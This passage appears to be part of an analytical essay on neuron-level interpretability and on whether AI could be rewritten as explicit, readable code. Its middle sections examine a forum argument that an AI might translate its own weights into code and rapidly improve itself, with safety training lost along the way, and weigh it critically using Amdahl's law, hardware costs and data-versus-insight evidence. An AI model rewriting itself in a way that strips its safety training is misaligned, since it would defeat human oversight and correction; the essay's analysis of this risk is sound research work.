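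Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Arora,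 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as specially trained features.

A name for part of a network is more useful if it predicts what that part does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage or a random text. They also switched neurons off and replaced their outputs with simulated ones based on the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. That is impressive for a sentence or two of English, but a program that got a quarter of each step wrong would probably soon fail.

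The number of steps is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so only a small share of neurons matters for any one word. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons, even though the share falls. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 for each word or piece of a word, and the largest needs about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, reading through the largest model's neurons for a single word would take about 2.4 working years, not including the time to study how they affect each other.

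Even if each neuron represented a single concept, the rest of the network would not all be as easy to interpret. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't pack concepts together but expects the vectors that carry information between layers to do so. Shone and Dunlap found that individual facts usually depend on many neurons, though most of those neurons have some connection to the fact. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the descriptions tested on nonsense, newly invented patterns, and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. People most want to predict a model's behavior on unusual inputs like these, which is also where expert systems used to fail without warning.

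Readable neurons already have practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can, and detect harmful text better than a keyword search. But classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected it better still, much as Graham's word statistics had beaten his rule about "click".

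### Would the code be any easier to understand?

Suppose somebody did turn an entire language model into code. Critics of explicit AI think it would be almost as hard to understand as the weights. The world is complicated, so any program that models it well must be enormous, and a program that a machine had extracted or learned wouldn't come with meaningful names. A line like

```
if concept_48213 and not concept_90077: concept_5561 = True
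```

is completely explicit and says almost nothing to a reader. The critics compare an image classifier made of 100 million weights with one made of 5 million lines of Python that contain a million meaningless variable names. They accept that the Python is a bit better, but think the difference is small.

Defenders of explicit code reply that even without good names for its parts, people can prove things about it, rewrite it without changing what it does, and search for the most readable version. Their example is modular addition, where `(a + b) % 113` is easier to understand than the network's sines and cosines. The critics consider this example unrepresentative because that line has no unnamed parts, and no program that short could do a task like recognising objects.

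Modular addition still illustrates what proof can do. Since 113 is prime and k is not a multiple of it, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) equals 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. The trigonometric program therefore always gives the same answer as the one-line version, so a programmer can safely use the one-line version instead. The same argument works for every other prime, whereas a test covers one prime at a time. But the proof applies to the formula, which the trained weights only approximate.

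Proofs also need an exact statement of what the program should do. That is easy for addition, but nobody can write down exactly how advice differs from manipulation. The defenders suggest more modest controls, such as limiting how many steps ahead the program can search. The critics answer that nobody knows how many steps a harmful plan would take, and that it might take fewer than a useful one.

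People understand some large symbolic models fairly well, though not all at once. Examples are the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects, and Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light. But people wrote and named the parts of these programs one at a time, so the programs are better evidence that carefully designed code can be understood than that machine-made code can be. The neuron descriptions help the defenders more, because if AI agents can give neurons useful names, they could probably do the same for `concept_48213`. The critics' objection would then be mainly about size.

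The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that starting with a readable program wouldn't help for long. Its author thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. The essay gives three reasons. First, short, well-understood code already trains transformers that are large and poorly understood. Second, Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Third, perfectly compressed data look random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a form of compression, a deep understanding of the world might look like noise to everyone else.

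In a comment on the essay, another contributor applies the first reason to the fact that tires are usually black. Writing this fact and all others like it into the source code would make the code hopelessly complicated. Otherwise, the program has to learn the fact, and only the learning procedure is readable, as was already the case with GPT-3.

The author calls the essay "intuitive speculation", and its mathematical reasons are weaker than its practical one. Legg's theorem implies that a capable predictor must be long, but a long text can be readable, as encyclopedias are. Compression makes a program unreadable only when it removes nearly all redundancy, and programmers deliberately add redundancy through names, comments and repeated patterns. Someone could in principle require a learner to do the same and accept a larger, slower program.

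Cyc gives some idea of what people would gain from being able to read an explicit program. Its staff could trace the mistake about the melted statue to a missing rule, but nobody had noticed the gap beforehand just by reading the rules.

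## The argument that a breakthrough in explicit design would shorten development

An AI might be able to rewrite its own code, and to read it much faster than Cyc's staff could read theirs. Some people therefore think that a return to explicit programs, once begun, would dramatically speed up AI development.

### Rewriting a network, then improving the code

A 2023 forum post, *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, sets out the argument. Its author was replying to people who thought AI could not improve itself suddenly, because every improvement to a neural network takes an expensive training run. The post lists its assumptions, and the ones that matter here amount to five premises:

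1. An AI becomes good enough at interpretability to work out the algorithms in its own weights.
2. It can write those algorithms down as ordinary code.
3. Code is easier to reason about than weights, so the AI can find improvements by thinking, without retraining.
4. The code runs efficiently enough on available hardware to compete with the network.
5. Intelligence can go far beyond what trained networks reach, and each improvement helps the AI to find the next.

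If all five hold, the AI could improve itself very quickly with only "its weights, pen and paper", without using the supercomputer that trained it. It could leave some parts as networks instead of translating everything. The author expected that safety training would not survive the change, which the title reflects, and wanted laboratories never to let an AI examine its own weights.

The author also compares learning with evolution. Steel bones would be much stronger than ordinary ones, but evolution can't produce them, because it works through small changes and a slightly steel-like bone is no use to an animal. An engineer who knows how to make steel can skip the useless intermediate stages. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it will tend to miss any algorithm that is useless until complete, whereas a programmer can write the whole algorithm at once.

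This is a fair description of gradient descent, and the network that learned to add with sines and cosines is a good example. But people got the benefits of steel without replacing their skeletons. Similarly, a language model can get exact arithmetic by running a line of Python to multiply two numbers, without changing its weights. The comparison also depends on every important ability having an equivalent of steel. The author asks how anyone can be confident otherwise, but concedes that nothing hard-coded comes close even to GPT-2.

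Another proposal is to skip the trained network and write a readable program from the start. Its proponent, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of quicksort, a short sorting program. Any programmer can read the code and see why it works. A program for general intelligence would be far longer, but it could be built from modules made of smaller modules, down to pieces of a few instructions each. The researcher was "pretty sure" such a program exists, and was baffled that none of the 20 to 40 colleagues they had spoken to was looking for it.

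An explicit design for intelligence may well exist, but that is little indication of how long it would take to find. The same was true of Newell and Simon's claim that some symbol system would be intelligent. Quicksort is easy to understand partly because "sorted" has an exact definition, and most of the tasks an intelligent program must do have no such definition.

### How much of thinking is like arithmetic?

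The main evidence offered for the second premise is modular addition, where one line of code can replace a whole network. Another argument for it is that any network is a mathematical function, so someone could approximate it with a polynomial and drop the smallest terms. This is true but not much help, because the polynomial has so many possible terms to begin with. Each layer of GPT-3 takes in 12,288 numbers for each word. To calculate just one output, a polynomial in that many variables has about 309 billion possible terms that multiply three variables together, while all of GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

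One commenter objected that a network could never understand itself, because that would take a larger network, which only a still larger one could understand. This isn't very convincing because, as the author replied, an AI could study one part of the network at a time, as human researchers do.

A commenter who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades gave a more serious reply. They agreed that brains do arithmetic in a "wildly inefficient way", but thought that arithmetic was at one end of a spectrum and most thinking was near the other. Their example was planning, which people probably do with something like Monte Carlo tree search. The search takes only a few lines of code, but it is useful only with good estimates of which ideas are relevant and which look promising, and those estimates depend on a vast number of learned associations. The commenter expected that nothing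 would compress these associations much better than a smaller network.

The author answered that any tree search buried in a network's weights is probably far worse than the same search in ordinary code. They could both be right. Stockfish's developers kept a hand-written search and replaced the hand-written judgement with a network. So a rewrite would probably be partial, and a standard formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the benefit. If code takes over a fraction f of a system's running time and does that part k times faster, the whole system speeds up by a factor of

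1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of the running time replaced (f) | Speed-up if the code is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the code is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

The part that stays a network soon takes up most of the running time. If that part accounts for half of the original running time, even infinitely fast code can at most double the speed. The dramatic gains the author has in mind would require well over 90% of a model's work to be like arithmetic. Nobody has measured this share for a language model, but the commenter thought it was small. Models can already hand exact calculations to other programs, so some of the easiest savings have probably been made.

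The author called the fourth premise, about hardware, "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", because engineers have already made matrix multiplication extremely fast. A leading AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it multiplies large tables of numbers. A hundred ordinary processor cores, running code full of IF statements, might manage 5 × 10¹¹, or 2,000 times fewer. If the rewritten code needed only a thousandth of the network's operations, it would still take twice as long on those cores, so k would be 0.5, and replacing half of the network would cut the whole system's speed by a third. These are round numbers, networks seldom use a chip's full speed, and some explicit code runs well on AI chips. But slower hardware could easily cancel out a large saving in operations.

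### Few insights or much content

The same commenter also objected that learning matters at least as much as speed. Turning a network into fixed code "helps with one but destroys the other", because gradient descent can no longer adjust it. A program that contains information about people, products or the news has to keep learning, whereas a program for arithmetic can stay as it is because arithmetic never changes.

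The author replied that they had meant the algorithms a network learns, and that people had designed the learning procedure. The distinction affects how much a single good idea could achieve. One idea might greatly improve a short program that learns, such as the few hundred lines that define and train a transformer. A program that already contains the knowledge, as Cyc was meant to, would probably need millions of separate improvements. An AI that rewrote its own learned algorithms would end up with a program like Cyc. It could keep the code up to date by editing it, but it would have to reason about where to put each new fact.

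In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar question at length. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work might let a small team build an AI that improved itself very fast. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from knowing many things, and that many organisations would accumulate this knowledge gradually. He defended Cyc, while Yudkowsky, who believed more in clever design, had a low opinion of it.

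Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was very accurate about what happened. Content mattered enormously, as Hanson expected, but language models acquired it by training on text rather than from hand-written rules. The training methods were fairly simple, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but they needed far more computing power than his view suggested.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much better training text and better recipes for building and training models had each contributed. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply,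 the total is about 44-fold, and data account for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

This favours Hanson, though less clearly than it seems. Part of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering web pages, which are insights too. The comparison also starts in 2019, so it leaves out the transformer, which was invented two years earlier and is one of the biggest insights of the past decade. The models were also tiny, and the largest used 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of an outside estimate for GPT-4. Size matters because some design changes hardly help small models but help large ones a great deal, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the network for each word makes a small training run 1.1 times more efficient and a very large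 one 4 times. Tests on small models would therefore tend to undervalue insights.

### A new way of learning

Some of the people who expect a sudden breakthrough have a new learning method in mind. A 2025 version of their argument starts from the human brain. People have only about 25,000 genes to describe the whole body, so the brain's initial design must be fairly simple, yet brains of this design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. According to the argument, if researchers found a comparable learning algorithm, it might reach human level after training on a single gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computation used for the largest models of 2022. Progress from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might then take no more than two years and 30 person-years of research.

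At most, the brain is evidence that a compact program can learn a lot. That doesn't support GOFAI, because genes don't contain a knowledge base and a child spends many years learning. The result of that learning could also be as unreadable as any network's weights.

The argument's numbers are also doubtful. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a good gaming graphics card, though an efficient design might not need an equivalent of every connection. Critics add that researchers have tried several alternatives to the transformer, which have matched it but not clearly beaten it. That could mean scale matters more than design, or only that all these networks have the same weakness.

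The 2025 argument also assumed that language models would struggle to go beyond what people already know. These models have since found proofs that no human had found, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A better learning method may still exist, but there is now less reason to think progress depends on finding one.

### What would become faster

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes a timeline in which an AI first becomes better than people in most fields, then may need a couple of years of research to understand its own workings, and only after that starts to rewrite itself. On this account, the breakthrough would shorten the period between AGI and something much more capable, but it would not bring forward the first AGI.

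An explicit program written by people or today's coding agents, as in the constructability proposal, could in principle make AGI arrive sooner. But it would first have to catch up with neural networks, which keep improving.

Even then, skipping training would have a limited effect on the speed of development. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, and infers that OpenAI completed two generations of base model five to six months apart. Suppose training accounts for four months of a six-month cycle. If rewriting code made training unnecessary and everything else took as long as before, new generations would arrive three times as often, which would be a very large change but not an overnight one. Going much faster would also require speeding up the work of coming up with ideas, testing them and checking that the result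 is safe. An AI that could do all this work quickly could also improve neural networks quickly.

Progress with networks already seems to be speeding up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right next word (or piece of a word) used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

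None of this required a return to explicit design. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes today's techniques as mostly ways of harnessing "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a huge amount of data. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

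The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates the change. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. By a rough calculation, the total fall over two years at the old rate and nine months at the new one is about 0.16, which averages 0.06 a year, a little under three times the old rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

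*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. So the slow years before 2026 were not as slow as the loss suggests. In April 2026, before OpenAI published its figures, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

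### How long a new approach would take

A breakthrough on paper might still need years of development. The transformer appeared in 2017, but ChatGPT didn't come out until 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the next delay could be much shorter, because most of those five years went into scaling up, and companies now have the computing power to try a new idea at full size.

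The essay also estimates how soon a new approach might arrive, using a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance was a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t / (a + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. These are very rough guesses because the rule is based only on elapsed time.

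The same reasoning is less encouraging for explicit design. If its last comparable success was XCON, which Digital's factories were using by 1980, the 25% point is about 15 years away. Existing data centres would also help less, because companies filled them with chips designed for matrix multiplication. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* itself predicts that AGI will use neural networks, and probably deep learning, whatever else changes.

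### Early evidence of a breakthrough

Predicting text would be a good early test of progress in explicit design, because a program wouldn't have to be generally intelligent to do it well. Pachocki's measure works for anything that assigns probabilities to the next word, so researchers could score a hand-written or AI-written program the same way as a network. Segerie and Gédéon's target of matching GPT-2 would be a good first goal, provided the program didn't simply contain a huge table of learned numbers. To guard against that, researchers should consider the program's total length as well as its score.

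The first evidence for the rewriting argument would be a translation into code of part of an ordinary trained model, not one designed to be easy to read. The code would have to run faster than the part it replaced and work as well on unusual inputs. The 2026 symbolic approximation of a language model's vectors doesn't meet this standard, because the network still did all the calculating. As researchers translated more of a model, they could also measure f, the share of the running time that code can take over.

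After that, someone would have to keep improving the code without any retraining. A single gain would not be enough, since AlphaEvolve and Stockfish's developers already produce those. The total improvement would depend on whether the gains shrink. If the first rewrite makes a system 10% better and each later one achieves nine-tenths of the gain before it, the system will never become more than 2.7 times as good as it was at the start. If every rewrite makes the system 10% better than the last version, it will be 117 times as good after 50 rounds.

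Outsiders might not notice a breakthrough in explicit design at first. An explicit improvement to how a model reasons could leave its pretraining loss unchanged, so outsiders would see only that the model had become much more capable without a larger training run. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, and was largely why o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. To tell which method had caused the gain, outsiders would need to see the code, or at least run the model with the new code switched off.
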